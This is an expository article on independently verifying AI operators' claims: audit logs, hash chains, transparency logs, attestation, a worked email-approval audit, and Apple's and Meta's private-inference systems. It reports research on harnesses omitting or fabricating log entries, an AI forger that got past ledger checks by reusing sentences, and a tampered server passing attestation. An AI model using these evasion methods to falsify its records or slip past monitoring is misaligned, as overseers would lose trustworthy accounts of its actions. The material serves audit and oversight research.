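# Layered Independent Verification of Claims Made by AI System Operators

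## What it takes to check an operator's claim

Companies that build or run AI systems claim, for example, that a person approves each action a system takes, that nobody keeps users' data, that a model passed a safety test, or that an incident happened the way the company described it. These companies, called operators here, hold most of the evidence for their own claims. In layered independent verification, several parties, some of them outside the operator's control, record, countersign or examine that evidence before anyone relies on the claim. The series of checks that leads from the operator's claim to an outside verdict is called an assurance chain.

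An operator might claim that "every action our agent takes is logged". An agent is an AI model that acts through tools, for example by reading files, sending emails or running commands. The model only produces text. A surrounding program, called the harness, turns that text into actions and usually writes the log too. Anyone who wants to test the claim will ask for the log, but if the harness didn't record an action, the log would still look complete.

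A record can be incomplete without anyone intending it. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, ran SWE-agent, a widely used harness for programming tasks, exactly as its developers released it. SWE-agent accepts one tool call per turn. When the model sent three in one reply, the harness rejected the reply, asked for a single call, and saved a record that contained neither the reply nor the rejection. For this or one similar reason, the records of 19 out of 28 runs were missing tool calls that the model had made. The researchers found the gaps only because their test environment kept a second record outside the harness. They also looked at sixteen agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. Language models read the source code for this finding and no human re-checked it, though models from two vendors agreed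 that none of the sixteen qualifies.

Commercial products have had the same problem. Microsoft publishes a list of administrative actions that Copilot Studio, its tool for building agents, logs by default. Datadog Security Labs tested that list in August 2025 by performing the actions on its own agent, waiting 24 hours and searching the log (*Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio*, 2026). Four kinds of event were missing, including changes to an agent's login requirement and to its conversation logging. Microsoft reproduced the gap and fixed it by October. Datadog later found that two of the four were being logged only intermittently. Microsoft's engineers could not reproduce this, so Datadog's testing is the only evidence of the relapse.

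In another Microsoft product, the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot, a user could keep file access out of the audit log by changing the wording of a request. According to Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*, when a user asked for a summary of a file without a link to it, Copilot produced the summary and left the audit log empty. heise online's *AI assistant* describes an empty entry rather than a missing one, but in both accounts the log did not show the file access. Microsoft fixed the fault in August 2025 and told the person who found it that it did not plan to disclose it.

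### The assurance chain

A check that does not lean entirely on the operator's log has five steps.

| Step | Question | For the logging claim |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | What exactly does the operator assert? | Which actions, by which agent, in which period |
| Evidence | Which records bear on it, and who wrote each one? | The agent's log, and the records of the systems it acts on |
| Witness | Who outside the operator's control recorded or countersigned the events at the time? | An outside mail provider with its own delivery record |
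| Analyst | Do the records, laid side by side, bear the claim out? | Someone who matches deliveries against log entries |
| Verdict | What may a reader now believe, and how firmly? | A written conclusion, with its limits |

The first step, stating the claim precisely enough to check, takes more work than it seems to need. SWE-agent refused the calls it failed to record, so an operator could argue that they were never "actions", and the wording of the claim doesn't settle whether they were. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, calls a claim auditable only if it specifies the policy and its version, the actions and period it covers, the records an auditor can obtain and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a decision. "Our agent is safe" specifies none of these. A usable version of the logging claim would be narrower, such as "every email that the agent sent to an outside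 address in March appears in the agent's log, with its recipient and attachment." The rule has to be set before anyone examines the records, because an operator and an auditor who have both seen the result will each be tempted to choose the definition that suits them.

As evidence, Zhao asks that the agent's log and an independent record be checked against each other. An independent record is a record of the same events made by someone other than the party under examination. A delivery missing from the log is an omission, and a log entry with no matching delivery may be an invention. The independent record must also be made at a point that every relevant action has to pass through. Otherwise, the comparison covers only the actions that happened to pass through it.

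A witness has to be in place while the events happen, whereas an analyst can arrive months later. How independent the witness must be depends on whom the reader distrusts. Zhao accepts a mail gateway run by another team in the same firm, since the team behind the agent cannot alter the gateway's log. That is enough for a manager who doubts the agent team. A customer who doubts the firm needs a record that the firm cannot alter. In this stricter sense, a witness is a party or device outside the operator's control.

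A careful analyst may not be able to make up for the lack of a witness. Dai and colleagues changed one item in each of 115 records and asked readers whether anyone had altered them. One AI model flagged 49% of the altered copies and 5% of the untouched ones. Another flagged 85% of the altered copies, but also 42% of the untouched ones. Human readers, voting in groups of three, flagged 37% of the altered copies and 10% of the untouched ones. The researchers had polished the changes so that they would not stand out, which made the test hard, but a deliberate forger would take the same care.

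Zhao allows three verdicts: supported, contradicted and undecidable. One email that the agent sent is enough to contradict the March claim if it appears in the delivery record but not in the agent's log. Supporting the claim is harder because the evidence must cover every email in the period. If a record that the rule requires is missing, the verdict should be undecidable, and the analyst names the missing record. Even a supported verdict cannot rule out an action that bypassed every recorded path, such as a message sent through a private webmail account, because it would appear in neither log.

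Published work uses other names for the witness and the analyst. Zhao, like Dai and colleagues, uses "second writer" for a witness or the keeper of an independent record. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "auditor" and "assessor" for the outside party that examines the evidence, and accountants use "practitioner".

### Integrity and completeness

Operators often answer doubts about a log by calling it tamper-proof. Those doubts can concern the log's integrity, meaning that nobody has altered the entries since the harness wrote them, or its completeness, meaning that the harness recorded every relevant event. The usual tool for integrity is the hash chain.

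A hash function, written H below, turns any piece of data into a short fingerprint. Changing one character of the data changes the fingerprint, and with a modern function nobody knows a practical way to find two different texts with the same one. In a hash chain, each entry's fingerprint also takes in the fingerprint before it. Suppose that an agent's log has three entries: at 10:02 it read a contract, at 10:04 it emailed the contract to a lawyer, at 10:09 it deleted a draft. The harness computes:

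- h1 = H(entry 1)
- h2 = H(entry 2, h1)
- h3 = H(entry 3, h2)

If the operator changes the recipient in entry 2, an analyst who recomputes the second fingerprint gets a value that differs from h2, which reveals the change. The operator can replace h2 as well, but h3 was computed from the old h2, so the third fingerprint no longer matches. Deleting entry 2 breaks the chain in the same way. The operator's only remaining option is to recompute every fingerprint from the altered entry onwards, which takes a fraction of a second and produces a valid chain. Only someone who kept the old h3 can expose this. The same is true if the operator cuts off the end of the log, because the first two entries on their own form a valid chain.

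Suppose instead that the agent sent a second email at 10:06, to a journalist, and the harness wrote no entry for it. The log holds the same three entries as before, so h1, h2 and h3 have the same values as if the second email had never been sent, and no calculation on them can distinguish the two cases. An outside copy of h3 does not help either, because it matches in both. Zhao proves in general that a signed and chained log cannot by itself show that it is complete.

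A hash chain also can't detect an entry that was false when it was written. Dai and colleagues added one to the log of aider, a programming agent, and then made the harness misreport its runs. In 14 runs the harness left out a reply from the model, in another 14 it inserted a sentence the model had never produced, and the chain verified on all 28.

### Commitments, transparency logs and attestation

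In the three-entry example, nobody outside held h3. A commitment is a fingerprint of this kind, lodged with an outside party so that later changes to the record can be detected. It reveals little about the record's content and takes almost no space to store. The operator can rewrite entries undetected until it lodges a fingerprint that covers them, so an operator that lodges one once a day has up to a day to alter an entry.

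A transparency log is an append-only public list whose history outsiders can check for alteration. Browsers and website owners already rely on such lists for the certificates that identify websites. The keeper of the list combines fingerprints of the records in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on until a single fingerprint, the root, stands for the whole list. *Verifiable AI Provenance Framework (VAP)* (Kamimura, 2026) describes the two proofs that this structure permits. It is a personal proposal to the internet standards body IETF and is still a work in progress. An inclusion proof shows that a given record is in the list. A consistency proof shows that today's list extends yesterday's, with nothing removed or changed. A dishonest keeper could still rebuild the entire list, so Kamimura suggests periodically publishing the root to systems the keeper doesn't control.

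These proofs can expose the removal of an entry that was once in the list, but they can't detect an event that nobody submitted. Kamimura therefore claims too much in presenting them as a test of completeness. Numbering the entries, which Kamimura also recommends, has the same limit if the harness assigns a number only when it writes an entry.

Attestation is a statement, signed by a machine's hardware, of which software the machine is running. A verifier compares the statement with the values it expects and passes the result to whoever has to decide whether to trust the machine. For the logging claim, attestation could establish that the operator runs the published version of a harness rather than an altered one. It would not have helped with SWE-agent, because the published version itself dropped the calls.

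### The assurance engagement

Accountants have a procedure for testing one party's statement on behalf of others. *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), governs assurance work on subjects other than historical financial information, and its definitions don't limit it to financial subjects. In an assurance engagement, a practitioner gathers evidence about a subject for which another party is responsible, evaluates that subject against criteria, and reports a conclusion meant to increase users' confidence. The standard counts omissions as misstatements, so it covers incomplete logs.

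Before accepting the work, the practitioner must establish that the criteria are suitable (relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable) and available to the report's readers. The practitioner must also expect to obtain the evidence needed for a conclusion, and must give that conclusion in a written report. If the practitioner expects the client's restrictions to prevent a conclusion, the practitioner must decline the work unless the law requires it. An operator that gave access only to its agent's log could well create that situation. Zhao's four elements of an auditable claim adapt these preconditions but leave out the profession's rules on sampling, auditor independence and how large an error must be to matter.

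The standard also requires the practitioner to state how much confidence the conclusion carries. Under reasonable assurance, the practitioner reduces the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level and gives a positive opinion, for instance that the log records every outside email the agent sent in March. Under limited assurance, the practitioner does less work, accepts a higher risk, and states the conclusion negatively, saying that nothing came to the practitioner's attention to suggest that the log leaves emails out. A hurried reader may confuse the two conclusions, but the second would be true even if the practitioner had looked in few places. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues apply the idea to AI companies with four grades, the AI Assurance Levels, the lowest of which is called "limited assurance".

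### History

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, April 2020) responded to a problem with companies' published ethics principles, which was that outsiders had no means of holding companies to them. It proposed verifiable claims instead, meaning falsifiable statements whose likelihood people can assess using evidence and arguments, and ten mechanisms to support them. The institutional mechanisms are third-party auditing, red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave), bounties for finding flaws, and the sharing of incidents. The software mechanisms are audit trails, interpretability research and privacy-preserving machine learning. The hardware mechanisms are secure chips, precise measurement of computing power, and computing resources for academics. On auditing, the report asked only for a task force to study how to conduct and fund it. In March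 2024 NTIA, a United States government agency, argued in *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024) that those who release AI systems should have to prove that the systems perform as claimed, and it treated independent evaluation as a prerequisite for any certificate. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to allow automatic logging, a duty that now applies from December 2027 for some uses and August 2028 for others, but Zhao points out that the Act does not specify which records would settle a given claim. Most outside assessment still relied on public information and public products, which Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues consider too little to support meaningful assurance. The audits they proposed in January 2026 rest on "deep, secure access to non-public information", including model internals, records of how a company makes decisions, and interviews with its staff.

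## Does a person approve every email an AI agent sends?

Zhao applies the method to an invented operator's statement that "a person approves every external email". The operator's agent is allowed to read one folder, summarise it and email documents. Zhao made up the records to teach the method and ran no agent, so the case shows how an auditor can reason from records to a verdict, but not how often real agents send email without approval.

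The scenario continues one from *Auditable Agents* (2026), an earlier framework by Nian, Yuan and colleagues, including Zhao. That framework is for judging whether a single action complied with a policy, while the new scenario covers a month of email.

### Rewriting the claim

Nobody can check the firm's statement as it stands, because it doesn't specify a period, define approval, or identify a record that would show an approval. Published claims often have such gaps. Chaudhury's *From Claim to Check* examined 61 claims by 12 developers of AI models and judged only 21% of them directly verifiable from the information released with them.

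In Zhao's rewritten version, the firm claims that all the agent's outgoing emails with attachments in March complied with version 3 of a policy called P-7. Zhao fixes four elements before anyone opens a record:

- Policy and version: P-7 requires each such email to fall within a grant, which is a permission issued by the firm's authorization server. The grant must name the recipient and the attachment's fingerprint, and a signed-in person must have approved it before the email went out. A grant that the agent obtained on its own behalf does not count.
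- Actions and period: the claim covers emails with attachments that the agent sent outside the firm from 1 to 31 March 2026.
- Records and writers: the agent writes the agent log, the authorization server writes the grant log, and the mail gateway writes the delivery log. Every external email has to pass through the gateway, which computes the fingerprint of each attachment itself.
- Decision rule: one email in scope that violated the policy contradicts the claim. Support requires evidence that the records captured every email in scope and that each one complied. Anything else leaves the claim undecidable.

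When a violation is a missing item, such as a grant, the auditor can establish it only if the log that should contain the item is complete for the relevant period.

The rewritten claim is weaker than the original sentence. One grant may cover several documents for the same recipient, so a person can approve a batch in one step. Emails without attachments are out of scope, so an agent could paste the text of a contract into a message without breaching the claim. A customer who remembers only the original sentence would then read too much into a favourable verdict. *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) addresses this misreading by requiring the record of a contested decision to state what the decision does not establish.

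### Five states of the evidence

Zhao then varies the records that the auditor receives. Each state, from A to E, holds different evidence about the March claim.

| State | Agent log | Grant log | Delivery log | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: configuration only | Not supplied | Not supplied | Not supplied | March claim undecidable |
| B: email tx-19 | Names a grant | Holds that grant, with a user's approval | Delivery with the same recipient and fingerprint | This email complies |
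| C: email tx-23 | Confirmation in the chat interface, no grant | Complete, with no matching grant | Delivery with the same fingerprint | March claim contradicted |
| D: email tx-31 | No grant, and no identifier to match it with other logs | Lost for that hour | Cannot show an approval | This email undecidable |
| E: an extra email | Three emails | No grant for the fourth email | Four emails | Fourth email undecidable |

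In state A, the auditor has only the agent's settings. They include an approval step and let the agent email any address, although its task involves only one outside lawyer. The settings show what the agent can do, but not what it sent in March.

In state B, the three logs agree about email tx-19. The authorization server recorded the user's approval at 10:02:11, and the gateway recorded the delivery at 10:02:15. Because a different system wrote each log, the finding doesn't rest on the agent's account alone. But the finding covers only one email, and confirming the March claim requires the same match for every other delivery.

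State C concerns email tx-23, which the agent sent to press@example.net on 6 March. The agent's log contains a confirmation from its own chat interface, under the account of a user named alvarez. P-7 requires a grant, but the grant log contains none for tx-23. That single email contradicts the March claim, even if every other email complied. Alvarez may well have meant to send it, and the verdict does not rule that out.

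The distinction between a confirmation and a grant follows AIMS, a draft internet standard for the identity and authorization of agents. According to the draft, which Zhao quotes, such confirmations "do not by themselves constitute authorization". The agent's own software wrote the confirmation, so an auditor who accepted it as proof of approval would be relying on the audited party's word.

The verdict in state C holds only if the grant log is complete, and Zhao stipulates that it is. An auditor of a real firm would have to establish this, and a missing entry is no easier to see in the grant log than in the agent log. The server issues each grant as a signed token, so if the log omitted a grant for tx-23, the firm could correct the mistake by producing the token.

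State D shows why the stipulation matters. The firm lost an hour of the grant log when it moved its storage, and email tx-31 falls within that hour. No surviving record holds a grant for the email, but someone may have approved it, so reporting a violation would be an error. The auditor reports the lost log separately, as a record-keeping failure. This treatment is fair to an honest firm, but a dishonest one could make a violation undecidable by deliberately losing the log for that hour. Zhao leaves open who should bear the uncertainty when the records don't settle a case. A customer could reasonably refuse to rely on a firm whose emails are repeatedly found undecidable.

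In state E, the agent log has a valid signature and an intact hash chain, but it lists three emails with attachments while the gateway lists four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth by an unlogged route, the log may have lost the entry, or a person may have used the account. The claim doesn't cover emails sent by a person, and the gateway identifies the account but not the program or person using it. If the gateway also recorded which program sent each email, the auditor could determine whether the agent sent the fourth. If it did, and a complete grant log contained no matching grant, that would contradict the claim.

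None of the five states ends with the March claim supported.

### The same-records argument

Zhao proves that some of these limits don't depend on the auditor's skill. The proof concerns sound rules, which return "supported" only when the claim is true and "contradicted" only when it is false. Suppose the auditor has only the agent log.

1. In one possible history of March, the agent sends two emails, a and b, and both have valid grants. The claim is true.
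2. In another, the agent also sends email c without a grant, and its log leaves c out. The claim is false.
3. The agent log lists a and b in both histories, so the auditor holds identical evidence.
4. A rule that works from this evidence must return the same verdict in both. "Supported" would be wrong in the second history, and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first.
5. A sound rule can therefore return only "undecidable".

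However many approved emails an agent's log lists, the log would be the same if the agent had sent one more without approval and left it out. A log that only the audited party writes can therefore never support the claim that a person approves every email.

One established exception is enough to refute the claim, whereas supporting it requires evidence that rules out every history with an unrecorded violation. Suppose the gateway records c as an email from this agent, and a complete grant log holds no grant for it. Every history that fits those records contains an unapproved email, so the auditor can tell that the claim is false without knowing anything about a, b or any other email.

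Soundness is a stricter standard than the reasonable assurance accountants give, because a sound rule is never wrong and reasonable assurance allows a low risk of error. If the gateway log covers all outgoing email, an accountant could check a sample of the March deliveries against the grant log and reach a positive opinion. Zhao's rule would still return "undecidable" until someone had checked every delivery. Sampling doesn't help when the agent log is the only record, because a sample of its entries can't include an email that the agent left out.

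### Three conditions for support

The same argument yields three conditions that the evidence must meet before an auditor can support a claim of this kind.

The first is coverage. The evidence must rule out an unrecorded violation, and for this the March claim relies on the gateway's delivery log.

The second is authorization. Independent records must show that a person approved each action and the details that determine its effect, here the recipient and the attachment. If only the agent records approvals, it could log one that nobody gave, and its log could be the same as if the approval were real, so no sound rule can support the claim. An independent record that omits the recipient is also inadequate, because the user might have approved a different recipient. The minimum audit fields in the AIMS draft include the requested action but not details such as its recipient, so an operator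 could meet that minimum and still be unable to support the March claim.

Zhao prefers that a person grant permission for a defined batch of emails rather than approve each one, because individual approvals may invite automation bias, the tendency to accept whatever a machine proposes. The case includes no data on which arrangement catches more mistakes. In either arrangement, the records can't show what the approver understood. People can't interpret a fingerprint, so the approver relies on whatever software displays the document.

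The third condition is that the auditor must check completeness separately from integrity. This follows from coverage, and it means that a tamper-proof agent log cannot replace the gateway's record. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), for example, describes a tamper-evident recorder for agents that stores fingerprints of its log on a blockchain, and it explicitly lists completeness as a non-goal.

The three conditions are necessary but not sufficient, because the agent might still have a way to send email that avoids the gateway.

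### Testing the assumptions

Zhao's proofs hold within a model, so an auditor has to check whether the model fits the firm. The model's most important assumption is that an independent writer is outside the audited party's control and accurately records whatever passes through it. The model also assumes that the audited party can't alter or forge the writer's records.

In the email case, the audited party is the agent and the team that runs it. The identity team exports the grant log and the IT department exports the delivery log, but both belong to the same firm as that team. For a customer who suspects the firm, all three logs therefore come from the audited party. Zhao's result then implies that no sound rule can return "supported", even if the logs agree on every email.

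The proof of contradiction also no longer holds for this customer, because it requires a grant log that the audited party can't change. In practice the finding would still be almost as convincing, because the firm could only produce a false contradiction by hiding a grant that clears the firm.

An outside copy of the logs' fingerprints would only partly help. *BioFirewall* (2026) describes a system for screening the work of AI agents that design genomes. The paper recommends such a copy because one administrator controls both the system's audit log and the program that verifies it. In the email case, an outside copy would stop the firm from secretly editing its gateway log in April, but not from switching off logging for an hour in March.

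A stronger remedy is to have an outside company deliver the email and keep the delivery record. Recipients' mail servers also hold records that the firm can't change, but an auditor can check only the recipients they know about, so they would miss an email to a journalist they didn't know the agent had contacted. Neither source shows whether anyone approved an email, so the customer would also need an independent grant log.

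Independence does not guarantee accuracy either. Microsoft, rather than its customers, writes the administrative log for Copilot Studio, and that log still failed to record four kinds of event. The lost hour in state D is a similar failure, with no sign of bad faith.

Zhao also assumes that an approval recorded under a signed-in account came from the account's holder. But someone else could record one using an unlocked computer or a shared password, as could an agent that can operate the user's browser. State E depends on a mail account that more than one party could use, so a real audit would also have to establish who could use the approver's account.

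The last assumption is that the audited party may leave actions out but never invents them. However, Brandes cites a survey of 100 practitioners by Chappidi and colleagues in which some respondents described colleagues who falsified records. Checking a record's form doesn't catch this, and a false record passed all four automated checks that Brandes built. In the email case, an invented email would show up as a log entry with no delivery. The verdict in state C is more vulnerable to false records because it relies on the agent's own entry to show that the agent sent tx-23, though an operator has little reason to invent evidence against itself.

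### An experiment with a log outside the harness

Zhao did not test the method. The proposed test would plant known violations in a complete set of records, delete fields or whole logs, and count how often auditors reach the right verdict, including "undecidable". Dai and colleagues ran real programming agents to test a narrower point, whether a log kept outside the harness reveals what the harness omitted from or added to its own record.

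In the researchers' first test, aider's hash chain verified on all 28 falsified runs. The researchers had inserted a small piece of code at the point where aider writes the model's replies to its record. In half of the runs, this code omitted the model's first reply. In the other half, it added a closing paragraph that the model had never written, claiming that the agent had re-run all the tests and they had passed.

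During the same runs, a separate process kept a second log, called a ledger. It recorded events at two points that a harness can't avoid: its exchanges with the model, and the programs it starts and the files it changes. A mechanical comparison that looked for messages in the ledger but missing from aider's record found all 14 omissions. A second one, which looked for messages in aider's record but missing from the ledger, found all 14 fabrications. Neither comparison flagged anything in 28 ordinary aider runs.

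In these first runs, aider had access to credentials that would have let it write to the ledger, but it never used them. The researchers repeated the 28 runs with separate credentials and no network connection except through the logging program, and the counts were the same.

The researchers also asked two AI models whether each record was a faithful account of its run. One model called 5 of 13 honest records unfaithful, and 7 of the 14 with a missing reply, which is too small a difference to separate the two groups. This fits the same-records argument, since an omission need not leave a trace. The same model flagged all 14 records with the added paragraph, which described a test run whose output appeared nowhere in the record. A fabrication can contradict the entries around it, so a careful reader may sometimes catch it.

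#### Harder tests

Dai and colleagues call the 28 runs their easiest test, because they knew in advance what was false. In a harder test, they altered one item in each of another 115 records, in five formats, and read each record without its original. The comparisons found 109 of the 115 alterations. They also raised false alarms, because harnesses legitimately write some text that never passes between them and the model, and the comparison rules have to exempt it. With only the exemptions the researchers had named in advance, the comparisons flagged 37 of the 115 unaltered records. Further exemptions cut this to one, but the researchers wrote them after seeing the records.

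They therefore fixed every rule before collecting 84 new runs, on three harnesses with a model from another company. The comparisons found 64 of 66 alterations. The check for fabrications flagged none of the 84 unaltered records. The check for omissions flagged 15, all of them SWE-agent records that really were missing tool calls. This is the best evidence that the method works on new records, though each new harness still needs rules written for its format.

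A forger that knew the rules and the ledger did better. The researchers gave both to an AI model and asked it to insert one fabrication into each of 100 records. All 65 attempts that used new text failed. The other 35 repeated a sentence that the model in the original run had produced, and all passed, because the rules required only that the ledger contain the sentence. After the first 50 records, the researchers wrote a stricter rule, which caught all 50 attempts in the second half. It also flagged 2 of 21 unaltered records from one harness.

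Another test concerned where the ledger is kept. In 11 runs, a modified harness changed a failed test result into a pass before the model or the record received it. The log of exchanges with the model therefore contained the same false result as the harness's record. The log of programs exposed all 11 cases because it held the failure code the test program had returned. For the March claim, a log of what the agent sent its model would likewise be a poor substitute for the gateway, which handles the email itself.

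#### How far the results reach

The experiment covers five harnesses and fourteen programming tasks, none longer than seven minutes, and a single operator ran everything. The test with the 28 falsified runs used only aider. None of the tasks involved a person approving anything, so the results bear on coverage and completeness but do not test Zhao's authorization condition.

Dai and colleagues also assume that whoever runs the ledger is honest. Their database prevents the harness from changing old entries, but the database's owner could remove that protection. The email case has the same weakness, since the party under suspicion may control both logs.

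The researchers checked part of the ledger against records that the operator doesn't control. The company that supplied the model for the 84 runs had stored its own copy of each exchange. The researchers retrieved all 708 copies, and every one matched the ledger exactly. When they later added two more harnesses, the company returned copies of only 192 of 268 exchanges for one and 234 of 316 for the other. Those copies matched too, but no outside record confirmed the rest. The company's copies also contain only what passed between the harness and the model, so they could not have exposed the falsified test results.

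## Checking what runs on a server that outsiders cannot enter

AI service operators often promise not to keep or read what users send them. This promise is harder to check than the March claim about emails, because an operator can copy a user's data inside its own data centre without sending anything through a gateway that could record it. Encrypting the data so that the operator's servers cannot read it would not help, because the model can only process readable text.

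Apple and Meta both use attestation, which lets a user's phone check which software a server is running before sending any data. Outside researchers study that software for ways it could leak data. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, rank evidence about AI agents by how strong a forger it can withstand. From weakest to strongest, the ranking is the agent's own account, the operator's logs, records whose fingerprints an outside party holds, and records made inside attested hardware. Provided that nobody has compromised the hardware, the operator could not have falsified records of the last kind even before giving a fingerprint to the outside party.

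### Apple's privacy claims

Apple's AI features run smaller models on the phone, tablet or computer itself and send harder requests to larger models on servers. Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 to handle those requests. Its technical overview, Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, makes three claims:

- The service uses a person's data only to carry out that person's request.
- It deletes the data after returning the response and keeps none of it in any form.
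- Nobody at Apple can see the data, including staff who administer the servers.

Apple accepts that outsiders can't check such claims about an ordinary cloud service. If a service states that it doesn't log certain data, researchers generally have no way to confirm it, and a new version could start logging that data without anyone outside noticing. Apple therefore set five requirements for the design:

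- Stateless computation: personal data leaves no trace in the system once the user has the response.
- Enforceable guarantees: technical barriers, rather than rules for staff, protect the data.
- No privileged runtime access: administrators have no way around the protections, even during an outage.
- Non-targetability: an attacker can't pursue a chosen person's data without attacking the whole system, which Apple would be likely to notice.
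- Verifiable transparency: researchers can test the guarantees, and can confirm that the servers run the same software they tested.

### The path of a request

Suppose a user asks an iPhone for something that its own model can't handle. Apple describes the following sequence:

1. The phone prepares the request, which consists of the prompt, the desired model and some settings. The routing information sent with it doesn't identify the user. A single-use credential shows that the request is valid without linking it to a person.
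2. The phone contacts the service through a relay run by another company, which hides the phone's internet address from Apple.
3. Apple's load balancer, the program that distributes requests, offers the phone a small group of servers. It doesn't know who is asking, so it can't steer a particular person towards a server that an attacker controls.
4. The phone checks each server's certificate, which the server receives only after Apple has inspected its hardware.
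5. The phone reads the server's attestation, which contains fingerprints, or measurements, of the code on the server. It looks for a match in a public transparency log of software releases. If there is none, the phone doesn't send the data.
6. The phone encrypts the request so that only servers that passed these checks can open it. The relay and the load balancer can't read it.
7. A server decrypts the request, runs the model, returns the response and deletes the data.

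Because of the comparison in step 5, phones would refuse to send data to any server running software that Apple had left out of the log. To run altered software on users' data, Apple would first have to publish the software's fingerprint in the log, and it could not later remove the entry without detection.

The phone can't confirm the deletion in step 7, because the deletion depends on what the listed software does. Apple says the servers have no remote login or general-purpose logging, and that only predefined logs and metrics can leave them. It also says each server encrypts its storage with random keys that it replaces at every restart, so nobody can read data from before the restart. Someone has to examine the software to check these claims.

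### What outside researchers can inspect

Apple promises to publish the binary of every production version of the software, which is the form the servers run. Researchers can calculate a binary's fingerprint and compare it with the log. Binaries are hard to read, and Apple publishes source code for only some of the security-critical parts. Apple may also wait up to 90 days after a version enters the log before publishing its binary, so phones can accept a version for weeks before outsiders can study it. Because the log already holds the fingerprint, Apple can't use the delay to give researchers a different version from the one it ran.

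Researchers can also run the software on a Mac. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes the Virtual Research Environment, a set of tools that simulates one of the servers. Researchers can use it to check the log's consistency, start a listed release, send requests to demonstration models, and modify the software to see how it behaves. The simulation needs an adapted boot process and operating-system kernel, so it isn't an exact copy of a production server.

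This access has exposed at least one fault that attestation missed. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) announced in July that a researcher at the security firm had earned $150,000 for finding it. According to Clubic's *Il reçoit 150 000 dollars pour avoir réussi à hacker Apple*, the researcher could collect data about individual requests, such as their length and the app that sent them, but not their text. A server he had tampered with produced the same attestation as a clean one, because the attestation covered the installed software but not the files he had added. He worked only in the research environment, and Apple has fixed the fault.

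### What users must take on trust

Apple designs the chips in the original servers, approves the software and controls the certificates that phones check. The security firm Trail of Bits reviewed the announced design in *PCC* (2024) and concluded that attestation gives users only limited guarantees, because Apple effectively owns the attestation keys. Whoever controls those keys could in principle certify a server that reports an approved fingerprint while running different software, and a phone could not detect this. Apple also supplies the program that performs the checks on the phone.

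Outsiders observe part of the hardware process. Apple takes high-resolution images of each server's components during manufacturing, seals the server, and inspects it again when it reaches the data centre. Several Apple teams compare their data, and an observer unaffiliated with Apple monitors the process. Apple has also commissioned an independent SOC 3 audit of its controls over the system that prepares servers for use. The auditor reports whether those controls worked throughout the audit period. The observer serves as a witness for the hardware and the auditor as an analyst, but users can't repeat their checks.

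Even if Apple never misuses its keys, an attested program may still leak data. *AI Identity* (2026) points out that a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a processor that the machine's owner is not meant to be able to read or alter, will faithfully run whatever code it is given. An attestation can show which release of the program is running, but someone has to study that release to learn whether it leaks data. Finding no leak is weaker evidence than a matching fingerprint, because the researchers may have missed a leak.

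### Private Cloud Compute on Google's servers

In June 2026 Apple announced that it would also run Private Cloud Compute in Google's data centres, for its most demanding AI features. InfoQ's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud for the First Time* (2026) describes three layers of hardware protection, from NVIDIA's graphics processors, Intel's processors and Google's Titan security chip. Apple's five requirements remain the same.

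The change reduces reliance on a single hardware maker. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, software attestation for any component that could leak user data if compromised relies on hardware from at least two independent vendors, so one vendor's keys are not enough to vouch for false software. This partly answers Trail of Bits' objection, but only for the servers at Google, and Apple still decides which software its phones will trust.

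Apple also keeps an append-only ledger of the Google hardware in the service, so that nobody can secretly add a server. It promises to publish all the binaries and to let researchers in its bounty programme use live servers set to a research mode. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026) add in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* that Apple and Google built the host software beneath the sealed area as open source so that outsiders can inspect it.

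Apple planned to phase in the full set of protections during a preview over the summer, so at that stage its five requirements partly described protections still to come. Apple also promised an updated security guide for later in the year.

### WhatsApp's Private Processing

WhatsApp encrypts messages so that only the people in a conversation can read them, and its owner, Meta, cannot. But to summarise messages with a large AI model, the app has to send their text to a server, and Meta built Private Processing for this. Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI Tools on WhatsApp* (2025) states that no other system, including Meta's own, may access the data while the service handles it. It also requires that any attempt to change this either stop the service or become publicly discoverable, and that researchers be able to verify the guarantees independently.

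Meta relies more on outside companies to run the checks than Apple does. NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025) explains that Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, keeps the transparency logs. These logs list the approved software images and fingerprints of the prompts that instruct the model, so an outsider could also notice a change in those instructions. Fastly runs the relay between users and Meta.

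| | Private Cloud Compute | Private Processing |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Apple | Meta |
| Hardware makers | Apple; at Google's data centres, Intel, NVIDIA and Google | AMD and NVIDIA |
| Log of approved software | Published by Apple | Kept by Cloudflare |
| Relay that hides users' addresses | A third party | Fastly |
| Outside examination | Published binaries, bounties, a SOC 3 audit | Reviews by NCC Group and Trail of Bits |

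Because Cloudflare keeps the log, Meta can't change past entries alone. But Cloudflare records only which software Meta has approved, and doesn't vouch for its quality. Meta commissioned two security firms to examine that. NCC Group's cryptography, hardware and AI teams spent 115 person-days on the message-summarisation service, according to CyberInsider's *WhatsApp's AI system passes security audit but with asterisks*. Trail of Bits spent 12 weeks of effort on Private Processing. CyberInsider's *WhatsApp private inference pre-launch audit uncovered critical flaws* (2026) describes that work as a mix of design analysis, infrastructure testing and code review. heise online's *Writing Help* counts 49 findings in the two reports, 21 from NCC Group and 28 from Trail of Bits.

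### Faults the auditors found

Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) rates eight of its 28 findings as high severity, four as medium, four as low and twelve as informational. The firm's *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (April 2026) explains the most instructive ones, several of which would have let an attacker read messages while the phone still received a valid attestation.

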